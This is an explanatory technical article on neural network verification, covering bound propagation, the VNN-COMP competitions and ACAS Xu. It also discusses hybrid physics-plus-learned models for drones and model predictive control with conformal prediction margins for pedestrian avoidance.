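A trained network is a fixed calculation with known weights, so engineers can prove limits on its output for every input in a region without making assumptions about the world. To establish that the output is correct, they must compare it with a specification or an explicit model.

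Take a network with one input $x$ and two neurons. Each neuron applies the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x+1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \quad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Let $x$ be anywhere between −2 and 2. Interval propagation follows the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

1. $x+1$ lies between −1 and 3, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3.
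2. $x-1$ lies between −3 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.
3. $y$ therefore lies between $0-1=-1$ and $3-0=3$.

The true range of $y$ is 0 to 2. The calculation gives 3 because it combines the highest $h_1$, which occurs at $x=2$, with the lowest $h_2$, which occurs only when $x$ is 1 or less. No input produces both. In a deep network, every layer can add more of these impossible combinations, until the limits are too wide to be useful.

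Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on $x$, by enclosing it between two straight lines. Over this range,

$$\tfrac14(x+1) \le h_1 \le \tfrac34(x+2), \qquad \tfrac34(x-1) \le h_2 \le \tfrac14(x+2).$$

Subtracting the upper line for $h_2$ from the lower line for $h_1$ cancels $x$ and gives a lower limit on $y$ of −0.25. Subtracting the lower line for $h_2$ from the upper line for $h_1$ gives an upper limit of 2.25. The width of the range has shrunk from 4 to 2.5, and the true width is 2. The lower line for $h_2$ can have any slope between 0 and 1, but with a slope of exactly 0 or 1 the upper limit on $y$ would still be 3. Good verifiers therefore search for the best slopes.

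Case splitting removes the remaining slack. If $x$ is at least 1, both neurons are active and $y = (x+1)-(x-1) = 2$. If $x$ is at most 1, the second neuron outputs zero and $y = h_1$, which lies between 0 and 2. Together the two cases give the exact range, 0 to 2. With 300 neurons there could in principle be $2^{300}$ cases, so verifiers split only until the limits are tight enough to settle the question.

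Some methods divide the input region instead of splitting neurons. TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that also calculates how likely each range of outputs is when the input is uncertain, though so far only for small networks.

### What verifiers can now handle

An annual competition compares verifiers on identical problems. The 2025 round had eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation, optimised slopes and case splitting. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's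 coding tool Claude Code. These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Violation found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
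| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes such methods as unlikely to scale to modern networks with millions of neurons. The VGG16 proofs suggest that size alone is no longer the obstacle, at least for limited changes to a single image. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and the team behind α,β-CROWN, which supplied the transformer cases, had left out the easy ones. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic sign cases, and the winning tool found pixel changes that altered the classification in 36 of them.

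Most of the image problems test whether the classification stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. This describes road scenes poorly, because a pedestrian who moves half a metre changes thousands of pixels by a large amount. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway by camera, researchers put a second network in front of the controller. This network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, so the verifier handles only four inputs. Several tools settled all 60 cases for the combined network. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and real taxiways may look different.

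Verifiers also have bugs. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations, the organisers penalised eight answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This may be a real advance, but the α,β-CROWN team had left nearly all cases with violations out of this benchmark, so it could reveal few false proofs. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

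Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, the winner proved 34 cases and found violations in the other 16. Two other tools found violations in 17. At least one case therefore has both a proof and a counterexample, and the organisers penalised neither. The likely reason is a rule allowing counterexamples to miss the stated limit by up to 0.0001. For a car, an engineer can avoid the ambiguity by proving a slightly stricter property than needed. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs.

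### ACAS Xu

The networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have been the standard test of verifiers for almost a decade. An early prototype stored its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

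In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties that the networks should have, along with a verifier called Reluplex. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. At the time, checking a property took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds per case, and three tools settled all 186 cases. PyRAT, one of the three, took one to three seconds on each of the first 45. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 cases in which the property holds.

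Each property concerns the network's output at a single moment, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move afterwards and on later advisories. The 139 proofs therefore do not rule out a collision, and a violation in one of the other 47 cases does not mean that one will occur. Bensalem and colleagues argue more generally that analysing a learned component by itself may miss risks that come from its interaction with the rest of the system.

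### Adding the plant

Reachability analysis combines bounds on the network's output with an explicit model of the plant. Engineers start with the set of all states the plant might be in and bound the commands the network could give over that set. They then use the model to calculate every state the plant could reach under any command within those bounds, and repeat the process from the new set for the next time step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the closed loop is safe for the period covered.

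Let $p$ be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and suppose the network's command moves it sideways by $u$ metres per step, so that its next position is $p+u$. Suppose also that the car starts with $p$ between −0.4 and 0.4, and that a verifier has proved that $u$ is within 0.05 of $-0.5p$ throughout this range. If the engineers keep only the extreme values, $u$ lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and the next position lies between −0.65 and 0.65. The car appears to drift outwards because the calculation combines a car on the far left with a command meant for the far right. Interval propagation was loose for the same reason.

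If they keep the dependence on $p$, the next position is within 0.05 of $0.5p$. The car is then within 0.25 metres of the centre after one step and 0.175 metres after two, and this bound approaches 0.1 metres with further steps. A car that starts within 0.1 metres of the centre stays within that distance. A side wind that pushes the car by up to 0.02 metres per step would raise the final bound to 0.14 metres. If the model omits the wind, the proof does not apply to a windy road, however carefully the network was verified.

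In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran applied reachability analysis to the ACAS Xu networks, working backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these generous assumptions, they found situations in which the networks' advice leads to a collision, a problem that five years of proofs about the networks alone had not revealed.

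Engineers can also use a verifier to check directly whether a system that starts in a given set of states always stays there. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, each with two to six state variables and the plant's equations built into the network. Three tools proved six of them and found violations in the other six. A related benchmark on drone stability models the drone with a small network trained to approximate its dynamics. The winner proved 68 of 80 cases, but these proofs apply to a real drone only if someone also bounds the learned model's error.

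### Staying close to a reference model

Reachability analysis follows sets of states one step at a time. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) instead bound how far the whole system can depart from a reference model that engineers already trust. The reference model has linear equations and a conventional controller $\pi^*$, while the real system has a nonlinear plant and a neural controller $\pi$.

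Both start in the same state, and the analysis follows the difference between them. If the real state is $x$ and the reference state is $\hat{x}$, the difference between the two commands has two parts:

$$\pi(x) - \pi^*(\hat{x}) = \left[\pi(\hat{x}) - \pi^*(\hat{x})\right] + \left[\pi(x) - \pi(\hat{x})\right].$$

The first is the training error, the amount by which the network fails to copy the conventional controller. The second equals the difference between the states multiplied by the network's slope somewhere between them. The plant's nonlinearity gets similar treatment. For a robot arm at angle $\theta$, gravity acts in proportion to $\sin\theta$, the linear model uses $\theta$, and between −90 and 90 degrees the gap between them is never more than 0.364 times the angle. Software then searches for a guarantee that holds for every nonlinearity within such limits. The result is a number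 $\gamma$ for which

$$\|y-\hat{y}\|_2 < \gamma\sqrt{\|d\|_2^2 + \|\hat{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the outputs of the two systems, $d$ is the command signal, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the squared signal added up over time.

For a simulated arm half a metre long, with a controller of 13 hidden neurons, $\gamma$ is 0.040. If the command and the reference arm both stay at 1 radian for four seconds and at zero otherwise, the right-hand side is $0.040 \times \sqrt{4+4} \approx 0.113$. An error spread evenly over the four seconds could then be at most 3 degrees. But the inequality limits only the total, so an error lasting a tenth of a second could reach about 20 degrees. Zenati and Aouf plot the limit as a band that the arm never leaves, which does not follow from this inequality. They also prove a theorem about the largest error at any instant, which a safety argument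 needs, but give no value from it for either of their examples.

The second example is a simulated Apollo-type lander descending on Mars, with a controller of three layers of 40 neurons. The relative error is at most 9.9%, 19.9% and 15.8% for the three position coordinates, and between 1.2% and 2.4% for velocity. In 100 simulated descents from more than 8 km away in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other, the lander missed its target by up to 170 metres in the first direction and 460 metres in the second. Zenati and Aouf also plot two individual descents, including a failed landing that stays within the computed bounds. So the bounds may be correct but too wide to guarantee a safe landing.

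The method also requires a known starting state and a controller that acts continuously, whereas a digital controller acts at intervals and with a delay. The method does not yet cover ReLU networks, because their slope jumps at zero, so it cannot be applied to the ACAS Xu networks or many image classifiers.

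## Combining a physical model with a learned correction

Engineers who know most of a plant's equations can train a network on the residual alone, such as the effect of wind on a drone. The next state is then

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + r(x_k, u_k) + e_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the command, $f$ is the explicit model, $r$ is the network's prediction of the residual and $e_k$ is the error that remains. To obtain training data, engineers record how the plant moves and subtract what $f$ predicts.

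The network has less to learn this way, because $f$ already accounts for gravity and other well-understood effects. Its errors also have less effect on the total prediction. Suppose the residual force on a drone is a tenth of the total force, and the network's output is off by 10%. The predicted total is then off by 1%, whereas a network that predicted the whole force with the same relative accuracy would be off by 10%.

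Where data are sparse, the prediction should rely on the physical model, so the correction $r$ should be close to zero there. A Gaussian process usually behaves this way because its estimate returns to zero away from the measurements. A ReLU network instead extrapolates linearly far from its data, and its output can grow without limit, so engineers have to cap the output or restrict how fast it can change.

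### How far the remaining error can push the system

Let $x$ be a drone's distance in metres from its target, and suppose that it changes at each step according to

$$x' = 0.9x + u + d(x).$$

The explicit model is $0.9x + u$, and $d(x)$ is a residual of at most 0.5 in either direction. If the controller does nothing about it ($u = 0$), the distance after $k$ steps is at most

$$0.9^k|x_0| + 0.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{k-1}).$$

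The effect of the starting distance shrinks towards zero, and the sum in brackets approaches $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The drone therefore settles within 5 metres of the target. At 5 metres, the system pulls it back by 0.5 metres per step, which is the most the residual can push it out.

Now suppose a network predicts $d$ to within 0.1, and the controller subtracts the prediction by setting $u = -\hat{d}(x)$. Only the prediction error still pushes the drone, so it settles within $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ metre. In general, the limit is the largest prediction error divided by one minus the factor that multiplies a deviation at each step, here 0.9. A planner can use that limit as its safety margin.

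A bad correction can increase the error. If the network predicts 0.5 when the residual is −0.5, the error is 1 instead of 0.5, and the limit rises to 10 metres. Capping the magnitude of the network's output at 0.5 keeps the error and the limit from exceeding these values.

Stronger feedback can also reduce the limit. With $u = -0.4x$ and no network, the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the drone settles within $0.5/0.5 = 1$ metre, the same limit as with the network. Using both reduces the limit to 0.2 metres. But strong feedback also reacts strongly to sensor noise and can make a system with delays oscillate. Learned corrections are therefore most useful when engineers can't safely increase the feedback.

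### Neural Lander

Close to the ground, the air under a drone's rotors gives it extra lift, which makes a precise landing difficult. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the forces that a standard drone model omits. They built the standard model from the drone's mass, 1.47 kg, and its thrust, measured on a test bench. A pilot then flew the drone by hand for about six minutes, mostly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 metres. They calculated the missing force at each moment from the drone's acceleration, and trained the network to predict it from height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it commands the rotors to produce.

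Adding the network reduced the same controller's height error on landing from 13 cm to zero. On an oval course that passed partly over a table, the height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 cm, but this was with a new network trained on flights around that table. A conventional way to correct a steady offset is an integral term, which adds up past errors and adjusts the control to counter them. Shi and colleagues tried one and found that its performance depended heavily on tuning.

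They also proved a limit on the position error:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\lambda\,(K - L\rho)}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the predicted force, and $\lambda$ and $K$ are the strengths of the position and velocity feedback. As in the example above, the limit is the error divided by the strength of the pull back to the target. The term $L\rho$ arises because the network takes the motor command as an input, while the command depends on the network's output. The controller therefore gives the network the previous command instead. This works if the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is small and the command changes little between updates. The constant $\rho$ limits this change relative to the tracking error.

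Shi and colleagues kept $L$ small with spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer during training so that the network cannot amplify a difference between inputs by more than a chosen factor. Networks trained without it sometimes gave the controller outputs so unexpected that the drone crashed. Their theorem assumes that $\epsilon$ is bounded but provides no way to find the bound. Calculating a limit in centimetres therefore requires a bound on $\epsilon$ from calibration data or from an assumption about smoothness.

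### Re-estimating the correction during operation

A correction learned in still air will be wrong in a gust, so adaptive controllers keep re-estimating it. Suppose the residual in the example is a steady push of 0.4 from the wind. After each step, the controller can calculate the actual push as $x' - 0.9x - u$ and move its estimate halfway towards that value. Starting from zero, the estimates are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on.

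If the push instead grows by 0.05 at every step, the estimate eventually lags by $0.05/(1-0.5) = 0.1$, and the drone settles within 1 metre. Moving the estimate all the way at each step would halve the lag but pass all the sensor noise into the command. Larger updates can destabilise the system. An estimate that moves 1.5 times the distance still converges if measurements arrive immediately, but swings more and more widely if they arrive one step late.

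O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combine adaptation with a learned model. They write the missing force as $\phi(x)\,a$, where the network $\phi$ describes how the force depends on the drone's motion and the 12 numbers in $a$ describe the wind. During flight, the network stays fixed and the controller updates $a$ 50 times a second. Updating the whole network that quickly would take too much computing power and could make its output unpredictable.

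The training data were 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds up to 22 km/h. Drones lean into the wind, so $\phi$ could have learned to infer the wind speed from the tilt instead of leaving $a$ to account for it. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind condition from the output of $\phi$, and trained $\phi$ to make that prediction difficult.

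They then flew a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide in a wind tunnel, for six laps of about six seconds each. These are the mean distances from the intended path, in centimetres:

| Controller | No wind | 15 km/h | 31 km/h | 44 km/h | Varying, 22–39 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI, a conventional adaptive method | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
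| Neural-Fly's adaptation without the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement over the fixed model comes from adaptation. At 44 km/h, adaptation alone reduces the error by 10.4 cm, and the network removes another 2.5 cm. The network helps most in varying wind, where it cuts the remaining error by almost half. It still helps at twice the highest wind speed in its training data, which is good evidence that separating the drone's motion from the wind works.

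These figures are averages, not bounds. O'Connell and colleagues also flew the 85 cm wide drone through 110 cm wide gates in an 11 km/h wind, with a minimum clearance of about 10 cm. In a 44 km/h wind, an average error of 8.7 cm would use up most of that clearance, and the error is sometimes larger than average. They prove that the tracking error shrinks to a limit that depends on the part of the force that $\phi$ cannot represent, the noise in the measured force, and how fast the wind changes. They do not give values for the constants in this limit.

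Adaptation also complicates conformal prediction, because the predictor keeps changing after calibration. Engineers can calibrate the whole procedure, including the updates, on complete flights, but this requires many flights in winds like those the drone will fly in.

### Penalties, built-in equations and projection

Instead of adding a network to the equations, engineers can train a network to obey them. A physics-informed neural network minimises

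$$\text{error on the data} + \lambda \times \text{violation of the equations},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the physics. This is a soft constraint. As Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, point out, physics in the training loss is active only during training, whereas physics in the architecture stays active in use. After training, nothing forces the network to obey the equations on a new input. Small violations can also add up when it predicts many steps ahead.

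A hard constraint holds for every input. One way to impose it is to build the equations into the model, as in the hybrid form. But a hybrid can still violate constraints its equations do not enforce, such as the fixed length of a pendulum's rod. Projection corrects this after each step by replacing the predicted state with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. Suppose the rod is 1 metre long and the model puts its end at (0.8, 0.7), which is 1.063 metres from the pivot. Dividing both coordinates by 1.063 moves the end to (0.753, 0.659), 1 metre from the pivot. This does not change the angle, so any error in the angle remains.

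*Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2025) compared these options on a simulated rotating body. A hybrid that didn't enforce the constraint had a mean error of 0.024 but violated the constraint by 0.495 on average. Adding a penalty raised the error to 0.090 and barely reduced the violation. Projection instead lowered the error to 0.019 and greatly reduced the violation. Across the paper's benchmarks, a fast approximate projection reduced average violations to about one ten-millionth.

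Projection can be slow and can fail. On a simple mass and spring, a network with a physics penalty trained in about five seconds, while one with exact projection took over 2.7 hours. On two of the six benchmark systems, some versions with projection produced no valid numbers. A controller that relies on projection therefore needs a way to handle steps where the calculation fails.

### Whether the network improves on the physics

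Spotorno and colleagues also predicted the voltage of real lithium-ion batteries as they discharged. A hybrid with only 68 trainable parameters beat a pure neural network with about 10,000, and a larger hybrid had 66% less error than a network with a physics penalty. This comparison probably overstates the hybrids' advantage, because all the models received raw measurements in physical units, which neural networks usually handle badly.

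Their results on simulated systems are more mixed. On a robot arm, the hybrid with projection did far better with 10% of the data than a penalty-trained network did with all of it, but the explicit model already contained the arm's entire dynamics, so there was nothing left to learn. On three of the other five systems the penalty-trained network was more accurate, and on the remaining two neither had a clear advantage. Known equations help a network little if they leave out the main effect. For the mass and spring, the built-in physics covered only how position changes with velocity, and the network had to learn the spring's force.

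A better test uses real flights. For *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark*, Busetto, Cereda and colleagues (2025) recorded about 75,000 samples from a 45-gram drone, at 100 per second. They trained models on three flight patterns and tested them on a fourth, in which the drone reached 3 metres per second and tilted up to 56 degrees. Each model received the drone's true starting state and the motor speeds for the next half second, and had to predict all 50 steps without further measurements of the drone's state.

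The physical model needs only the drone's mass and one thrust coefficient fitted to the data. The network has 18,500 parameters, and the hybrid adds a network of the same size to the physics. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, has 24,700. The benchmark adds up the mean errors over the 50 steps, and dividing by 50 gives these averages:

| Model | Position | Velocity | Orientation | Rotation speed |
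|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 35.6 cm | 0.78 m/s | 9.4° | 33.3°/s |
| Physics alone | 4.6 cm | 0.21 m/s | 5.8° | 33.3°/s |
| Physics plus network | 4.7 cm | 0.21 m/s | 7.1° | 33.2°/s |
| Network alone | 8.1 cm | 0.25 m/s | 6.9° | 40.8°/s |
| Recurrent network | 11.9 cm | 0.33 m/s | 6.5° | 41.1°/s |

Busetto and colleagues credit the hybrid with better long-range predictions. It clearly beats both pure networks on position and velocity, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the physical model. Compared with the physical model alone, the hybrid improves velocity predictions by only 2%, and it is slightly worse on position and clearly worse on orientation.

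The hybrid also had a difficult residual to learn. The usual equations for a drone's motors predicted the turning forces so badly that the researchers left those equations out and assumed the drone rotated at a constant speed. The first two rows therefore have the same error in the last column. The missing turning forces include a slow component that the network could not predict from the current state and motor speeds, and half-second training windows were too short to reveal it. In Neural Lander, by contrast, the missing force depended largely on height and speed, which the network received as inputs.

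Adding the network to the physical model also increases the computing time per step on the drone's own processor from 1.79 to 2.82 milliseconds, so the hybrid can compute only three steps ahead in each 10-millisecond control cycle. Engineers should always test the physical model by itself, because a hybrid can outperform a pure network even when its learned correction is useless.

### When the network distorts the physics, or the physics is wrong

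If engineers train both parts of a hybrid together and measure only the total error, the network can learn part of the physics that the physical model should represent, because adding any function to one part and subtracting it from the other leaves the total unchanged. Hassaballa and Lazar (2026) show this in *PE-MHL* with a cubic polynomial in place of the physics and a small network beside it. The sum of the two fitted the data well, but they had become roughly mirror images of each other, and neither was meaningful on its own.

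This matters for safety because engineers analyse the explicit part and may need to rely on it alone. Suppose training changes the drone's model from $0.9x$ to $0.5x$ and the network supplies the missing $0.4x$. The combined predictions are still right wherever there are data. But if a monitor switches the network off, the remaining model predicts that deviations halve at each step, when they actually shrink by only a tenth.

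Hassaballa and Lazar's remedy is to fit the physical model first and then train the network on the remaining error, with a penalty on any change to the physical parameters. They add further small networks one at a time, each fitted to the error that remains. In their polynomial example, this kept both the physical and learned parts meaningful. On a laboratory helicopter, their model had about a fifth of the test error of a single large network. They did not compare it with a first-principles model or with a hybrid without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence of how much the penalty helps. A simpler option is to measure the physical parameters separately and freeze them, much as Shi and colleagues did by weighing their drone and testing its motors.

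The explicit model may also be wrong from the start. In the additive form, the network can correct this where it has data. If the true system is $0.7x$ and the explicit model is $0.9x$, the residual contains $-0.2x$, which a network can easily learn. But this residual grows with $x$, so a bound of 0.5 on it holds only within 2.5 metres of the target.

Hard constraints tolerate less error in the physical model. If the pendulum hangs from an elastic cord, projection onto a fixed length will erase a correct prediction that the cord has stretched. Spotorno and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a wrong constraint can do more harm than using slightly wrong equations, and Piccinini and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between strong physical assumptions and the range of behaviour a model can represent. Engineers can guard against this by checking each equation against measurements and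 keeping only those that match, as Busetto and colleagues did when they dropped the turning forces. Constraints that follow from geometry or conservation laws are safer to enforce than those based on approximations.

### The gap between model and plant

Some researchers design the learned model so that they can prove its safety directly. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, train a model with a built-in energy function. Like a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, the model loses energy by itself and gains it only from outside inputs. At each point on the edge of a region enclosed by an energy level, the model loses energy at a rate $D$ and can gain at most $A$ per unit of input. The state cannot leave the region as long as the input stays below the smallest value of $D/A$ along the edge.

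On the nano-drone data, this model reduced the error of five-second predictions by 73% compared with an ordinary network. On the unseen flight pattern, it was less accurate than the ordinary network for the first half second, but its later predictions stayed within the region, while the ordinary network's error grew rapidly.

A model that cannot leave a region will predict that the drone stays inside it even when the real drone is about to leave. Betteti and colleagues concede that their certificates apply to the learned model and not automatically to the physical plant. Their reply is that engineers can include the mismatch in the condition. If the difference between model and plant can add energy at a rate of up to $M$, the input limit becomes the smallest value of

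$$\frac{D - M}{A}.$$

With $D = 1$ and $A = 5$, the limit is 0.2 without mismatch and 0.12 with $M = 0.4$. If $M$ exceeds 1, there is no guarantee. The mathematics is sound, but somebody has to establish $M$ on the real plant, and Betteti and colleagues leave this to future work. Establishing $M$ is harder for their model than for a simple hybrid, because the model's internal state is learned and need not correspond to anything a sensor can measure.

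In the hybrid form, the mismatch is the remaining error $e_k$, which engineers can measure in metres or newtons by comparing predictions with real flights. They need to bound it only where the system can go. Suppose they have shown that the error limit of 0.1 holds within 3 metres of the target. A drone that starts in this region is at most $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 = 2.8$ metres away after the next step, so it never reaches a distance they haven't tested. Even at the edge of the region, a single error would have to exceed 0.3 to push the drone out. But if the drone picks up a heavy parcel or ice forms on its rotors, the residual changes at every distance, and the engineers have to measure the error again.

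## Planning and control with a margin for prediction error

Model predictive control chooses actions by planning ahead with an explicit model. At each time step, the software starts from the system's current state and searches for the sequence of commands that the model predicts will give the best result over the next few seconds, a period called the horizon. It applies only the first command, then measures the state again and makes a new plan.

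Suppose a car plans two seconds ahead and makes a new plan every half second, so each plan has four steps. Let $x_k$ be the car's position after $k$ steps, $u_k$ the command, $f$ the equations of motion and $\hat{y}_k$ the predicted position of a pedestrian. The software solves

$$\min_{u}\; J(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \quad \|x_k - \hat{y}_k\| \ge 1 \ \text{ for } k = 1,\dots,4.$$

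The cost $J$ is low for plans that make good progress without harsh braking. The last constraint keeps the car at least 1 metre from the pedestrian's predicted position, and further constraints limit the steering and the brakes.

The alternative is open-loop control, which computes all the commands before the system starts and never corrects them. Lindemann and colleagues note that engineers usually avoid it for systems that must withstand uncertainty and noise.

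### Tightening the constraints

To allow for prediction error, the planner adds the error bound to the required distance. If the prediction is accurate to within 0.8 metres and the car must stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian, the planner keeps the car at least 1.8 metres from her predicted position. Control engineers call this constraint tightening. It also works for other rules. Suppose the rule is $c(x,y) \ge 0$, where $y$ is her real position and $\hat{y}$ is her predicted position. If $c$ changes by at most $L$ per metre of error in $y$, the planner requires $c(x,\hat{y}) \ge L \cdot b$, where $b$ is the error bound.

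The margin can differ from step to step. If the bound is 0.2 metres for half a second ahead and grows to 0.8 metres for two seconds ahead, the car plans to stay 1.2 metres away at the first step and 1.8 metres away at the fourth. Half a second later, the moment that was four steps away is only three steps away and its margin is smaller, so the car can often take a more direct path than it first planned.

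### Tubes

The car also departs from its own plan because of wind, bumps and errors in its equations. Suppose it drifts sideways by up to 0.1 metres per step. Without correction, the drift could reach 2 metres after 20 steps, and few streets would be wide enough for a plan that allowed for this.

A feedback controller can steer the car back towards the planned path. If it halves the existing deviation at every step, the deviation never exceeds $0.1/(1-0.5) = 0.2$ metres, as in the drone example. The car therefore stays inside a tube of radius 0.2 metres around its planned path, however long the plan is. The planner adds this radius to the margin and keeps the path 2 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. It must also reserve some steering for the feedback controller. Halving a deviation of 0.2 metres takes 0.1 metres of sideways movement, so if the car can move 0.3 metres sideways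 per step, the plan may use only 0.2.

With a hybrid model, the disturbance includes the error that remains after the learned correction, so a smaller error gives a narrower tube. Feedback can't reduce the error in the pedestrian's predicted position, because the car doesn't control her movement. Only a better predictor or newer observations can reduce that part of the margin.

### Planning with conformal regions

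*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal radii as the margins in model predictive control. It allows a 5% probability of failure per trip, split evenly over the steps.

The safety proof uses only the radii for one step ahead. At every step, the car moves to the first position in its latest plan, which the planner has just checked against a fresh prediction. If all these one-step predictions hold, every position the car visits is safe. The constraints on later steps matter because a car that looked only half a second ahead could drive towards a pedestrian at full speed until it was too late to brake. A longer horizon makes this less likely, but the proof doesn't rule it out. The proof assumes that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step.

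In the first simulation, a robot had to reach a goal among three pedestrians in 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. The prediction regions for the pedestrians were calibrated on 2,000 trajectories. In 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%, against a target of 95%), the pedestrians stayed within the regions predicted at the start for all 20 steps.

The second simulation used the driving simulator CARLA. A car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians, planning five seconds ahead and replanning twice a second for 30 seconds. It came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. That gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 4.7% on the failure rate with these simulated pedestrians.

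However, the theorem does not cover this experiment. The simulated car moved differently from the explicit model, so the researchers let the planner break the distance constraint, at a penalty, when no plan could satisfy it. For each number of steps ahead, they also used the smallest radius from any point in the trip. They had too little data to calibrate for all 60 steps, so they calibrated for 30, and that change alone doubles the permitted failure rate to 10%.

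### When no plan satisfies the constraints

A planning problem is infeasible if no plan satisfies all its constraints, and wide margins make this more likely. Suppose a pedestrian stands in the middle of a street 6 metres wide, with 3 metres between her and the kerb. A car 1.8 metres wide that must keep 1 metre away from her can pass only if the error bound on her predicted position is at most 0.2 metres. With a bound of 0.8 metres, the car has to wait. Waiting is feasible as long as the car can still stop in time, but if a new prediction suddenly puts her in front of a fast car, there may be no feasible plan.

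Wide prediction regions can block every path, so even a robot that can always stop may stand still in a crowd that people walk through easily. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Frequent replanning reduces it, because the regions for the near future are smaller.

A planner can also be left without a workable plan when the prediction changes. Suppose a car predicts that a pedestrian will be between 9 and 11 metres along a path in three seconds, and plans to cross the path at 12.2 metres. A second later, the prediction changes to between 10 and 11.8 metres. The car would now have to cross at 12.8 metres or beyond, but there is a wall at 12.5 metres.

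*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) solves this by keeping the old regions. If both predictions hold, the pedestrian will be between 10 and 11 metres, and crossing at 12.2 metres is still safe. The planner therefore has to satisfy the constraint for only one of the regions predicted so far, whichever is least restrictive. The rest of the old plan always meets this requirement, so if the first problem has a solution, all the later ones do too.

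This is safe only if all the regions hold at once with the stated probability. Stamouli and colleagues therefore score each calibration trajectory by its largest scaled error across all the times at which the network makes predictions and all the times it predicts. They also assume that the car follows its equations exactly and that every plan extends to the end of the trip. Planning that far ahead makes the first plan the hardest to find, because it relies on the longest predictions. In the CARLA simulation, no plan for the whole trip satisfied the constraints at the start, so keeping old regions would have helped only if the different calibration method had also made the regions small enough.

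The planner in *When Environments Shift* uses radii that allow for a shift in the environment. Its guarantee still assumes that the planning problem is feasible at every step, and larger radii make that assumption harder to satisfy.

### When the pedestrian reacts to the car

The guarantees so far assume that the car's actions do not change what pedestrians do. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true if the car drives conservatively. But suppose engineers collect calibration data with a car that passes people at 3 metres. The pedestrians hardly react, so the prediction errors are small and the planner allows the car to pass at 1.5 metres. At that distance people step aside or hurry, and the errors exceed the radius. If the engineers recalibrate with the new data, the radius grows, the plan changes, and the new data are out of date as well.

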